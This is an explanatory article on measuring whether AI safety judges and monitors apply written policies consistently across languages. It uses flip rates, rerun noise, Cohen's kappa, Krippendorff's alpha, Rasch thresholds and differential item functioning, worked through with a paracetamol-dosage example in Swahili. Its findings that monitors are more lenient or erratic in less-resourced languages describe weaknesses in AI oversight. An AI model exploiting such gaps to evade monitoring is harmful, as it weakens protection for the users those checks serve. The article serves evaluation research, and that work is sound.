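# Testing whether AI safety judges apply the same rule in every language

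## Safety judges, written rules and the measurement ideas behind the tests

A safety judge is a language model, or a purpose-built classifier, that reads text and decides whether it breaks a safety rule. Companies and researchers use judges because there is too much text for people to review. Most of what they know about judges comes from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the main archive of language-processing research, counted 650 papers on language models as judges of any kind, but only 33 that used them across several languages or in languages with little digital text.

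A judge that applies a rule strictly in English and loosely in Swahili gives Swahili speakers weaker protection. If it is stricter in Swahili, they lose help that English speakers get. Detecting either difference is partly a measurement problem, because researchers can observe a judge's verdicts but not how seriously a text breaks a rule. Educational testing has faced a similar problem for about a century, since a student's ability can't be observed directly and examiners differ in how harshly they mark. The tests for judges borrow heavily from that field.

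### From policy and case to verdict

A judge takes in a policy (the written rule) and a case, which may be a user's prompt, a chatbot's answer or a record of what an AI agent did with its tools. It returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with scores or an explanation. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's work into two steps. The judge first identifies the category of harm in the case, if any, and how severe it is. It then applies the policy to that assessment. An error in either step can produce a wrong verdict.

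Suppose a health chatbot's policy allows it to explain what a medicine does but not to recommend a dose for a particular person without telling that person to check with a health worker. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish three-year-old. The chatbot names an amount and adds that a pharmacist could be useful if the fever lasts. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as telling the parent to check. The judge has to decide, and it should reach the same decision when the parent and the chatbot write in Swahili. Mozilla.ai tested judges on a similar rule for a refugee-aid chatbot in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026).

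OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier isn't given the policy and infers the rule from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input along with the case, so a developer can change the rule without retraining the model.

Studies disagree about how much the written policy governs a judge's verdict. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that deleting the policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. When they changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new definitions required changing over 15%. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found a much larger effect. Switching from a strict to a lenient version of one policy changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.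 The difference is probably due in part to the test cases, because Weng and colleagues drew half of their main sample from cases on which strict and lenient human labels disagreed, where a change of wording is most likely to change the verdict. The disagreement between the studies matters for work across languages because a judge that ignores its policy will look perfectly stable when someone translates the policy.

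Judges do three main jobs. First, they grade safety tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade 1.9 million chatbot responses in ten languages. If such a judge is lenient in Swahili, the chatbot looks safer in Swahili than it is. Second, judges filter messages in live products. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as biology or self-harm and passes it to a slower model that reads the policy. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute. Third, judges watch agents, where they assess a whole sequence of actions. A judge that flags messages or actions during deployment is called a monitor, and its errors affect users directly.

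### Where the language can change

In the dosage example, the case, the policy, and the judge's reasoning and output can each be in English or Swahili. The language of any of them can change the verdict.

Changing the language of a case affects how the judge reads it. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example in Swahili. A judge treated the English "they're still learning" and the Swahili "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as similar in meaning, but a native speaker marked them as dissimilar because the Swahili is harsher. The judge and that annotator agreed 95% of the time overall, so a problem with tone is hard to see from the agreement rate alone. In the paracetamol case, tone determines whether a remark about a pharmacist is an instruction or an afterthought.

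*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) varies the language of the case and the language of the policy separately, across ten African languages including Swahili. The cases are conversations between a user and an assistant, in health and other fields. The scores below are F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when a judge misses violations or raises false alarms.

| Judge | Case and policy in English | African-language case, English policy | Case and policy in an African language |
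|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |

Changing the language of the case lowers each of these judges' scores by 12 to 15 points. Translating the policy as well has no consistent effect. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model loses another 30 points, while DynaGuard gains almost 8. Some of these changes may come from the translation rather than the judge. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate, and before they filtered out bad translations, the policies had lower average quality scores than the conversations in every language. In Igbo, the policies averaged 43 and the conversations 92. In Swahili, both averages were high, at 93 and 97.

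Mozilla.ai kept the answers fixed and changed only the language of the policy, from English to Farsi. One judge, Glider, became stricter: its average score for a set of 30 English answers fell from 2.46 to 1.26 on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 4. Another, FlowJudge, became more lenient on the same answers, and its average rose from 4.20 to 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. These are single runs on small sets, but they are enough to show that judges do not all become more lenient, or all become stricter, outside English.

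The language of reasoning is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it often differs from the language of the case. BabelGuard-7B, the judge in *BabelSafe* (2026), writes its reasons in English even for French input. There is some evidence that the choice matters by itself. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, forced a small model to reason in the user's language, and its performance fell by about two points on average. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports an international test of agents in which the organisers translated the evaluation prompts into the language of the task to see how this affected the judges' reasoning.

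Each of the three places can use either of two languages, which gives eight arrangements, so "we tested the judge in Swahili" is an incomplete description. The test may not have involved judging at all. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a multi-language evaluation of the models in a chat setting, which OpenAI notes does not directly assess how they classify content under a supplied policy.

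### Latent harm and the threshold

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, calls a quantity latent when people cannot observe it and must infer it from responses. The standard example is ability in mathematics. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use ten survey questions to infer where a comment falls on a latent scale of hatefulness, which runs from supportive speech through insult and dehumanisation to calls for genocide. A safety judge's equivalent is latent harm, the degree to which a case breaks the policy. An answer that only explains what paracetamol is for is low on this scale, while one that tells the parent to exceed the dose on the package is high.

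A judge also has a threshold, the level of latent harm at which it is as likely to say "unsafe" as "safe". The logistic curve connects the two:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(harm − threshold)))

When harm equals the threshold, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The probability rises to 0.73 when harm is one unit above the threshold, 0.88 at two units and 0.95 at three, and it falls symmetrically below the threshold. A high threshold therefore means a lenient judge. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with harm in place of a student's ability and the threshold in place of a question's difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the original form, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty.

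In an invented example, one judge has a threshold of 0.5 in English and 2.5 in Swahili, and the Swahili texts are perfect translations.

| Answer about paracetamol | Latent harm | P(unsafe), English | P(unsafe), Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the medicine does | −3 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Names a dose, mentions a pharmacist in passing | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Tells the parent to exceed the package dose | 6 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

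The judge most likely labels the middle answer "unsafe" in English and "safe" in Swahili, though the answer's latent harm is the same in both. The other two answers provide almost no evidence that the thresholds differ.

Changing a policy's wording should change the judge's threshold. In their lenient policies, Weng and colleagues replaced phrases like "must not" with "should avoid". A translator who picks a milder Swahili verb for "must not" has unintentionally written a more lenient policy, and a judge that follows it faithfully will pass more cases.

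The scale of latent harm has no natural zero. Adding 2 to both the threshold and every case's harm leaves every probability in the table unchanged. So if a judge flags fewer Swahili texts than English ones, we cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the judge is more lenient in Swahili or the Swahili texts are milder. To tell these apart, researchers have to hold something fixed. They use either translated copies that ought to deserve the same verdict, or anchors, which are items they assume work alike in both languages.

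### The same verdict, accuracy, strictness or relation

"The judge treats both languages the same" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Applying the same rule in every language can mean that a case and its translated copy get the same verdict. This is easy to check by counting the verdicts that change, but the count depends on the cases. If the test set is full of obvious cases, like those in the outer rows of the table, almost no verdicts will change even if the judge's thresholds in the two languages are two units apart. Verdicts can also change when the thresholds are identical. If a case sits exactly at the shared threshold, the judge is equally likely to give either verdict in each language, so two independent verdicts will disagree half the time.

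Applying the same rule in every language can mean being equally accurate in each. Suppose a judge reviews 100 cases in English and Swahili, 50 of them violations. In English, its only errors are passing 10 violations as safe. In Swahili, it catches all 50 violations but also flags 10 harmless answers. It is 90% accurate in both languages, but its errors expose people to harm in English and withhold harmless answers in Swahili. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay markers, recalls a similar long-standing finding about human raters, who can track a criterion equally well and still differ systematically in severity.

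A judge is equally strict in two languages if its threshold is the same in both, but its curve can still be steeper in one. Many studies add a slope, a number that multiplies (harm − threshold) in the formula. With a slope of 1, the judge flags a case two units above its threshold 88% of the time and a case two units below it 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 73% and 27%. A judge with the steeper curve in English and the flatter one in Swahili is equally strict in both languages but more erratic in Swahili, where it misses more cases above the threshold and flags more cases below it.

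In the strictest sense, applying the same rule means that the whole relation between latent harm and the judge's output is the same in both languages, for every criterion the judge scores. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. Where it holds, the thresholds are equal, accuracy is equal on the same mix of cases, and verdicts match except for chance differences. None of these results is enough to establish invariance. Cong and colleagues found that agreement can be much stronger at one level than at another, though they compared humans with models rather than two languages. They fitted separate statistical models to expert and machine ratings of 1,600 news summaries. With the larger language models as judges, the two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the rank correlation was 0.09 for how hard the ratings were to predict after accounting for quality and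 strictness.

A judge can be consistent across languages in any of these senses and still be wrong. For example, a judge that passes nearly everything is consistent in every language, and Mozilla.ai warns that FlowJudge's stable scores across English and Farsi may reflect this kind of leniency.

### Who is taking the test

To estimate thresholds and curves from real verdicts, a researcher has to decide what to treat as the student and what to treat as the exam question, or item. There are two workable choices.

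Judges can take the role of students, with each case as an item that they mark safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues published the closest design, although their students are chatbots. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations and modelled the chance of a safe response. Their formula includes each model's general safety, each prompt's general difficulty, and a term for a prompt being unusually hard in a particular language. Psychometricians call this last effect differential item functioning, which means that an item gets different results in two groups that are equal on the latent quantity. With judges in place of chatbots, the same formula could identify individual cases, such as an answer about paracetamol, that judges treat oddly in Swahili.

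The problem is that there are too few judges. In their main analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol used nine language models to rate 5,990 comments, and Cong and colleagues had 17 judges. By comparison, the hate-speech survey that Sachdeva and Boudol build on had 11,143 human raters. The judges are also not fully independent, since models from one developer tend to behave similarly, and Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from 16 base models run at different sampling settings. Collecting more cases does not help, because each new case has its own unknown position on the scale, which has to be estimated from only a handful of verdicts.

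The alternative is to treat the cases as the students, the criteria of a rubric as the items, the judge's answers as the responses, and the language of the case as the group. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) does this for English search results, where "documents take the test" and five yes/no criteria are the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also treats the judged text as the student, but uses reworded versions of the prompt as the items. For the dosage policy, the criteria might be whether the answer names an amount for a particular person, whether it fails to send that person to a health worker, whether the amount exceeds the package dose, and whether it ignores the child's age.

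Each new case adds one response to every existing criterion instead of bringing a new unknown item, so the gain in data is large. Schmidt and colleagues had 649 queries with 150 documents each, which gives 486,750 responses from a single judge at five criteria per document. If 2,000 paracetamol answers exist in each language, the share that meets a given criterion in Swahili has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with up to 17 points for a share based on nine judges' verdicts on one case.

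This design examines one judge at a time. It can show that a criterion works differently in Swahili, but not which cases are responsible. Four yes/no criteria also allow only 16 patterns of answers, so many cases are tied. The model assumes that the answers to different criteria are independent once latent harm is accounted for. That held reasonably well for Schmidt and colleagues, whose criteria had an average correlation of 0.60 before adjusting for latent harm and 0.12 after. It would fail for a judge whose overall impression of a response affects its answer on every criterion, which examiners call the halo effect.

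## Counting verdicts that change with the language

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it a set of cases and their translations and count how often its verdicts differ. This requires no human labels or statistical model. However, the count is hard to interpret alone, because a judge may give different verdicts on an identical case, and two sets of verdicts can match largely by chance.

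### Flips, reruns and the excess

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes between two versions. If a judge reads 500 answers about paracetamol in English and in Swahili and gives different verdicts on 60 of them, its flip rate is 12%.

Some of those 60 verdicts might have changed even if the language had stayed the same. Language models can give different responses to the same input, even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely next word. The rerun rate is the share of verdicts that change when the judge is run again on the same input. To measure it, Weng and colleagues ran each input three times and compared each pair of verdicts. The verdicts differed in 0.7% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

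The excess is the flip rate minus the rerun rate. With a rerun rate of 5%, the judge in the Swahili example has an excess of 7 percentage points. Subtracting the rerun rate can reverse a comparison between judges. When Weng and colleagues reworded an English policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku about 4%, but GPT-5.4-mini's excess was 1.1 points, which could be chance, and Claude Haiku's was 3.6.

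A short calculation shows what the excess measures. Suppose the judge calls a particular case "unsafe" with probability p in English and q in Swahili, and each verdict is an independent draw. An English and a Swahili verdict then differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two English verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two Swahili verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates leaves

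p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

This excess is zero only if the judge treats the two versions alike. For the borderline paracetamol answer in the earlier example, p was 0.73 and q was 0.27. The verdicts on the two versions differ 61% of the time, but two runs in the same language also differ 39% of the time, so the excess is 21 points.

Weng and colleagues reran only the original version of each input. This takes fewer runs but can hide a difference between languages. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give either verdict on a case in English but always flags it in Swahili. The verdict changes between languages 50% of the time and between English reruns 50% of the time, so the excess appears to be zero. Subtracting the average of the English and Swahili rerun rates (50% and 0%) instead gives an excess of 25 points. A test across languages should therefore rerun the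 judge in both.

The reruns should also come from the same period as the comparison. When Weng and colleagues repeated their tests later, Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict on 4.8% of reruns, up from 1.1%. Equivalent rewordings changed its verdict 3.2 points more often than reruns did, down from 7.6. They note that providers may have updated the models in the meantime.

Smaller effects take more cases to detect. For a judge with a rerun rate of 5%, Weng and colleagues' formula gives about 185 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 points, and 477 for an excess of 3 points.

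### Agreement corrected for chance

A judge that flags few answers will give most answers the same verdict in both languages, even if it rarely flags the same ones. For example, if it reads 100 answers in both languages and flags five in each, but only one answer is flagged in both, its verdicts still match on 92 of the 100.

| | Unsafe in Swahili | Safe in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 1 | 4 |
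| Safe in English | 4 | 91 |

The verdicts match on 92 of the 100 answers, mostly because the judge flagged so few. It flagged nine answers in at least one language and only one of them in both. If the judge had flagged as many answers in each language but none in both, 90 verdicts would still match.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the judge had flagged the same number of answers in each language but picked them at random:

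kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance alone would make both verdicts "unsafe" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both "safe" with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed flip rate to the rate expected by chance, which here is 1 − 0.08/0.095.

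Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two languages. It takes the share of language pairs with matching verdicts in each case, then averages these shares over all cases. It calculates chance agreement from the share of each verdict, pooled across languages.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool differ. In the example, 10 of the 200 verdicts are "unsafe", so this chance is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or 0.0955, and alpha is also about 0.16. Alpha is useful in practice because it can handle missing verdicts and, on a graded scale, can count a small difference between verdicts as less disagreement than a large one.

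All three coefficients depend heavily on how common each verdict is, which statisticians call the prevalence problem. Suppose the judge had instead flagged 50 answers in each language, 46 of them in both. The flip rate would still be 8%, but chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. If the judge calls everything "safe", the coefficients are undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

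A low kappa on a lopsided test set may therefore mean that the judge flags different cases in different languages, or that there are too few flagged cases to tell. The four counts in the table distinguish these explanations better than any single number. Calculating kappa for reruns of the same cases also helps, because the mix of verdicts will be similar, which makes a gap between the two kappas easier to attribute to language.

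### Low coefficients with few flips

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on parallel answers in 25 languages and reported an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But the problem with how the paper measured consistency still matters, because it can affect a test of any judge.

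The judges decided whether an answer was correct, or graded it from 1 to 5, in tasks such as questions about a passage, mathematics and summarisation. Averaged over the full table of results, kappa is 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades, both lower than the headline figure.

Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct answers because they could not find parallel wrong ones. An accurate judge would mark nearly all of them correct, and kappa is hard to interpret when verdicts are that lopsided. Since every answer was correct, a judge's accuracy, a, is also its share of "correct" verdicts, so the flip rate for an average pair of languages is (1 − kappa) × 2a(1 − a).

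| Judge | Task | "Correct" verdicts | Fleiss' kappa | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Questions about a passage | 92.0% | 0.37 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Summarisation | 65.6% | 0.54 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 | Questions about a passage | 79.0% | 0.07 | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | Translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 42% |

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 is the highest in the study, yet its verdicts on summaries differed between two languages about a fifth of the time. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.14 on the passage questions but changed just 4% of its verdicts. Llama 3.3, by contrast, was unstable. An average kappa of 0.3 combines these different cases.

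Another weakness of the design is that a judge approving every answer would have had perfect accuracy and no flips. Similarly, testing a safety judge only on harmless answers can't show whether it misses violations in Swahili.

Some of Fu and Liu's other findings need similar caution. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the passage questions. But its average grade also fell from 4.66 to 4.57, so part of the gain may come from a wider spread of grades. They also recommend a majority vote of three open-weight models. On yes/no verdicts, the vote's kappa was higher than the worst model's in four of five tasks, but higher than the best model's in only two.

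Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested a task closer to a safety judge's work. They gave six judges a chatbot's answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Three hundred of the answers concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Another 56 answered requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics, and most of these were refusals or standard disclaimers. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity.

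Vishnubhotla and colleagues report alpha beside raw overlap, the percentage of matching verdicts. These are the results for the safety criterion across the six languages:

| Judge | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Violence: overlap | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
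| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |

On the advice answers, Claude Haiku has the lowest overlap and the highest alpha. It labeled most of the English answers unsafe but used both labels often, so its verdicts had many chances to differ between languages. Command-A's two figures imply that it gave the rarer label in only about 13 of 1,800 verdicts, too few for a meaningful alpha. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the answers, gave every one the same safety label in every language.

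The refusal criterion is an even more extreme example. On the advice answers, Command-A and Gemma 3 both have an overlap of 99.89% and an alpha of 0.00. A single verdict that differed from the other 1,799 would produce exactly these numbers.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that only high overlap together with high alpha indicates real consistency. That is a sensible standard for declaring a judge reliable, but high overlap with low alpha does not show that a judge is unreliable, because it usually means that the test set had too few cases of one kind. The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from results where both figures are low. For example, when Command-A judged whether the advice contained enough warnings, it had 70% overlap and an alpha of 0.39.

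For the advice answers, replacing the judge changed more safety verdicts than translating the answer. In English, the six judges agreed with each other on safety only 74% of the time, less than any one of them agreed with itself across languages. Rewording the answer within English could also matter as much as translation. Gemini's overlap was 78% across English rewordings and 87% across languages, although some rewordings made the advice more or less confident, which could justify a new verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left the judges at their default temperatures and don't report how often verdicts change on a rerun, so some of the disagreement in every column is probably noise.

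A tester can avoid the prevalence problem by choosing cases so that about half deserve each verdict. But the flip rate then no longer predicts how often verdicts would change in live use, where most messages are harmless. Weng and colleagues, for example, oversampled ambiguous cases, which make up only about 10% of the source dataset.

### Which way the verdicts move

A flip rate treats a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right. Rerun noise should produce roughly equal numbers of each, so an imbalance suggests that language has a real effect.

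*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 items, each with an instruction, two answers and a label for the better one. A language model translated them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then picked the better answer, seeing each pair in both orders. Between 10.7 and 14.4% of their choices differed from the ones they made in English.

All four judges were most accurate in English. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published rates imply that switching from English to Chinese turned about 85 of 838 verdicts from right to wrong and about 33 from wrong to right. The imbalance was statistically significant for every judge in both Chinese and mixed text (p ≤ 0.011), though these p-values are somewhat too small because the test treats the two orders of each item as independent.

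Yin did not measure how often judges change their choices when rerun on the same input, but the effect of answer order offers a comparison. In English, swapping the two answers changed the judges' choices 12.1% of the time on average, while translating everything into Chinese changed them 12.7% of the time. Translation was therefore about as disruptive as answer order, which also should not affect the verdict. Swapping the answers had a larger effect in Chinese (14.9%) and in mixed text (18.1%) than in English.

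The judges were less accurate outside English, but they did not prefer English answers. Yin also asked them to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. They called a tie 82 to 98% of the time. When they picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Chinese in 15.0% of all comparisons and English in 2.6%.

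These results may not carry over to safety judges, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from comparing one answer with a policy. Some flips may also come from translation errors, since no bilingual reader checked the set. Excluding 19 items that an automatic check had flagged lowered the range of flip rates only slightly, to 9.1 to 13.8%.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested judging without translated copies. KC damaged good answers in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, for example by cutting sentences or altering numbers, and asked a judge to choose between the original and the damaged version. The judge chose the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. Swapping the order of the two versions changed its choice in 37% of pairs in English and 52% in Swahili. But KC tested only one small judge, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, on ten original answers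 per language, which are too few to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the particular answers.

Not all studies find a difference between languages. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that four AI judges and three legal experts gave to law exam answers in English and German. The gap between a judge's score and the experts' average did not differ significantly between the languages for any judge (p-values from 0.066 to 0.448). The comparison with experts is a strength because it tests whether a judge departs from a human standard more in one language than in the other.

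However, the sample had only 37 answers in German and 13 in English. With so few answers, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, so a moderate difference in strictness could easily have gone unnoticed. The questions in the two languages came from different exams, so flips can't be counted. German also has far more digital text than Swahili, and the result is weak evidence about languages with less text.

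### Stable verdicts and responsive verdicts

A judge that passes everything or ignores a translated policy will have a low flip rate, so a low rate alone does not show that a judge applies the same rule in every language. Weng and colleagues therefore test whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when a policy's wording changes but its meaning does not, and whether they change in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient.

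For the first side, they rewrote an English policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing phrases with equally strong ones ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the obligations, the exceptions and the default decision. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged.

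| Judge | Rerun rate | Excess, all equivalent rewordings | Excess, moved exceptions | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts above the rerun rate. The paper's abstract gives this as the maximum, but the full results include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini when the sentence structure changed. In one case, an agent had republished material from a public health website. DeepSeek judged this safe in all three runs under the original policy, but after "must not" became "is prohibited from", it judged it unsafe and cited copyright.

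When the policy switched from strict to lenient, all but one of the verdicts that changed, across all five judges, went from "unsafe" to "safe". For every judge, this switch changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewording did above the rerun rate. These figures suggest that Weng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

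Equivalent rewordings had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol, the largest and newest judge in the test, beyond its rerun rate. It still responded strongly to the lenient policy. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and English policies, and the model's high rerun rate means its verdicts are not especially repeatable.

Weng and colleagues combine the results in a Policy Invariance Score:

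score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess + 0.3 × wrong-way share + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

The score can't fall below zero, and a negative excess counts as zero. The wrong-way share is the proportion of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "safe" to "unsafe". The unreasonable share is the proportion of all rewording flips in which the case is clear-cut and the rewording is equivalent. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70 and DeepSeek 0.28.

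The unreasonable share influences these scores most, and it doesn't subtract rerun noise. The test uses five rewordings, three equivalent and two that slightly change the policy's emphasis. If half the cases are clear-cut and a judge's flips are pure noise, spread evenly, then 30% of the flips (0.5 × 3/5) will count as unreasonable, and the judge will score 0.55. GPT-5.6-sol had an unreasonable share of 31% and scored 0.54, which Weng and colleagues label "fragile". The separate components are therefore more informative than the total.

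They publish those components on a Judge Card, along with the model version, the date, the number of reruns and how the tester handled badly formatted answers. Gemini's excess, for example, was 7.6 points when the test left out unreadable verdicts and 26.6 when it counted them as flips. If a judge produces unreadable verdicts more often in one language, the choice between leaving them out and counting them could create or hide a difference between languages.

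A card also applies only to the policy the tester used. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess of the four smaller judges to the largest.

### The two-sided test with a translated policy

Weng and colleagues did not test other languages, but their method extends to translated policies. A tester would keep the cases fixed and prepare four policies: a strict one and a lenient one in English, and a Swahili translation of each. Bilingual annotators would compare the versions on the same six points. The judge would read every case several times under each policy. The invented results below show why all four policies are necessary.

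| Judge | English strict to Swahili strict, excess | English strict to English lenient, flips | Swahili strict to Swahili lenient, flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 48% |
| B | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| C | 2 | 50% | 6% |
| D | 20, nearly all to "safe" | 50% | 30% |

Judge A follows the policy in both languages, Judge B ignores it in both, and Judge C follows it in English but hardly responds to it in Swahili. A tester who compared only the English and Swahili versions of the strict policy would see almost no difference between these three judges. Judge D responds to the policy in both languages but treats the strict Swahili version as a milder rule. Either the translation is milder or the judge is more lenient in Swahili, and this test can't show which.

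The tester should also have a second translator produce another Swahili version of the strict policy. Moving the exceptions within an English policy changed 9% of DeepSeek's verdicts above its rerun rate, so a similar excess between English and Swahili policies might reflect sensitivity to wording rather than to language. The excess between the two Swahili versions measures that sensitivity to wording, and a language effect should be larger.

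The same approach works when the tester translates the cases instead of the policy. An answer about paracetamol and its Swahili translation should get the same verdict. If the tester then edits both to tell a parent to exceed the dose on the package, the judge should change its verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" in both languages.

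## Differential item functioning: finding the items that behave differently in one language

A flip rate can show that a judge treats English and Swahili answers differently, but not whether the difference affects the whole rubric or comes from one or two criteria. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can be used to find the criteria responsible. Educational testers developed it to find exam questions that are harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another group. For a judge's rubric, the criteria are the items, the cases take the place of the students, and the languages are the groups.

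### DIF and impact

Suppose a judge checks 400 English and 400 Swahili answers about paracetamol against four criteria. It marks "yes" on one criterion, "fails to send the parent to a health worker", for 67.5% of the English answers and 42.5% of the Swahili ones. The judge may be applying the criterion differently in Swahili, or the English answers may be worse.

To separate these explanations, the tester compares answers that are about equally harmful. The tester can't observe harmfulness directly, so the usual substitute is the total score, here the number of criteria the judge marks "yes".

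| Answers | English "yes" | Swahili "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| High total score | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

At each level of total score, the judge outputs "yes" equally often in both languages. The overall gap of 25 points arises only because more of the English answers have high scores. Psychometricians use the term "impact" for a difference between groups in the latent quantity itself. Dorans and Holland (1992) stress the distinction between impact and differential item functioning (DIF) in *DIF Detection and Description*, their account of the methods used at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation.

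Equal averages can also hide DIF. Suppose half of the English answers have low scores and half have high scores, and the judge marks the criterion "yes" for 40% of the low-scoring answers and 80% of the high-scoring ones. In Swahili, a quarter of the answers have low scores and three quarters have high scores, and the judge marks "yes" for 30% of the low-scoring answers and 70% of the high-scoring ones. The overall rate is 60% in both languages, but at each score level the judge is 10 points less likely to say "yes" in Swahili.

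If the Swahili answers are faithful translations of the English ones, the two sets should be equally harmful, so a gap between their average scores comes from the judge. But a gap on one criterion doesn't show whether the judge is less strict in Swahili overall or only on that criterion.

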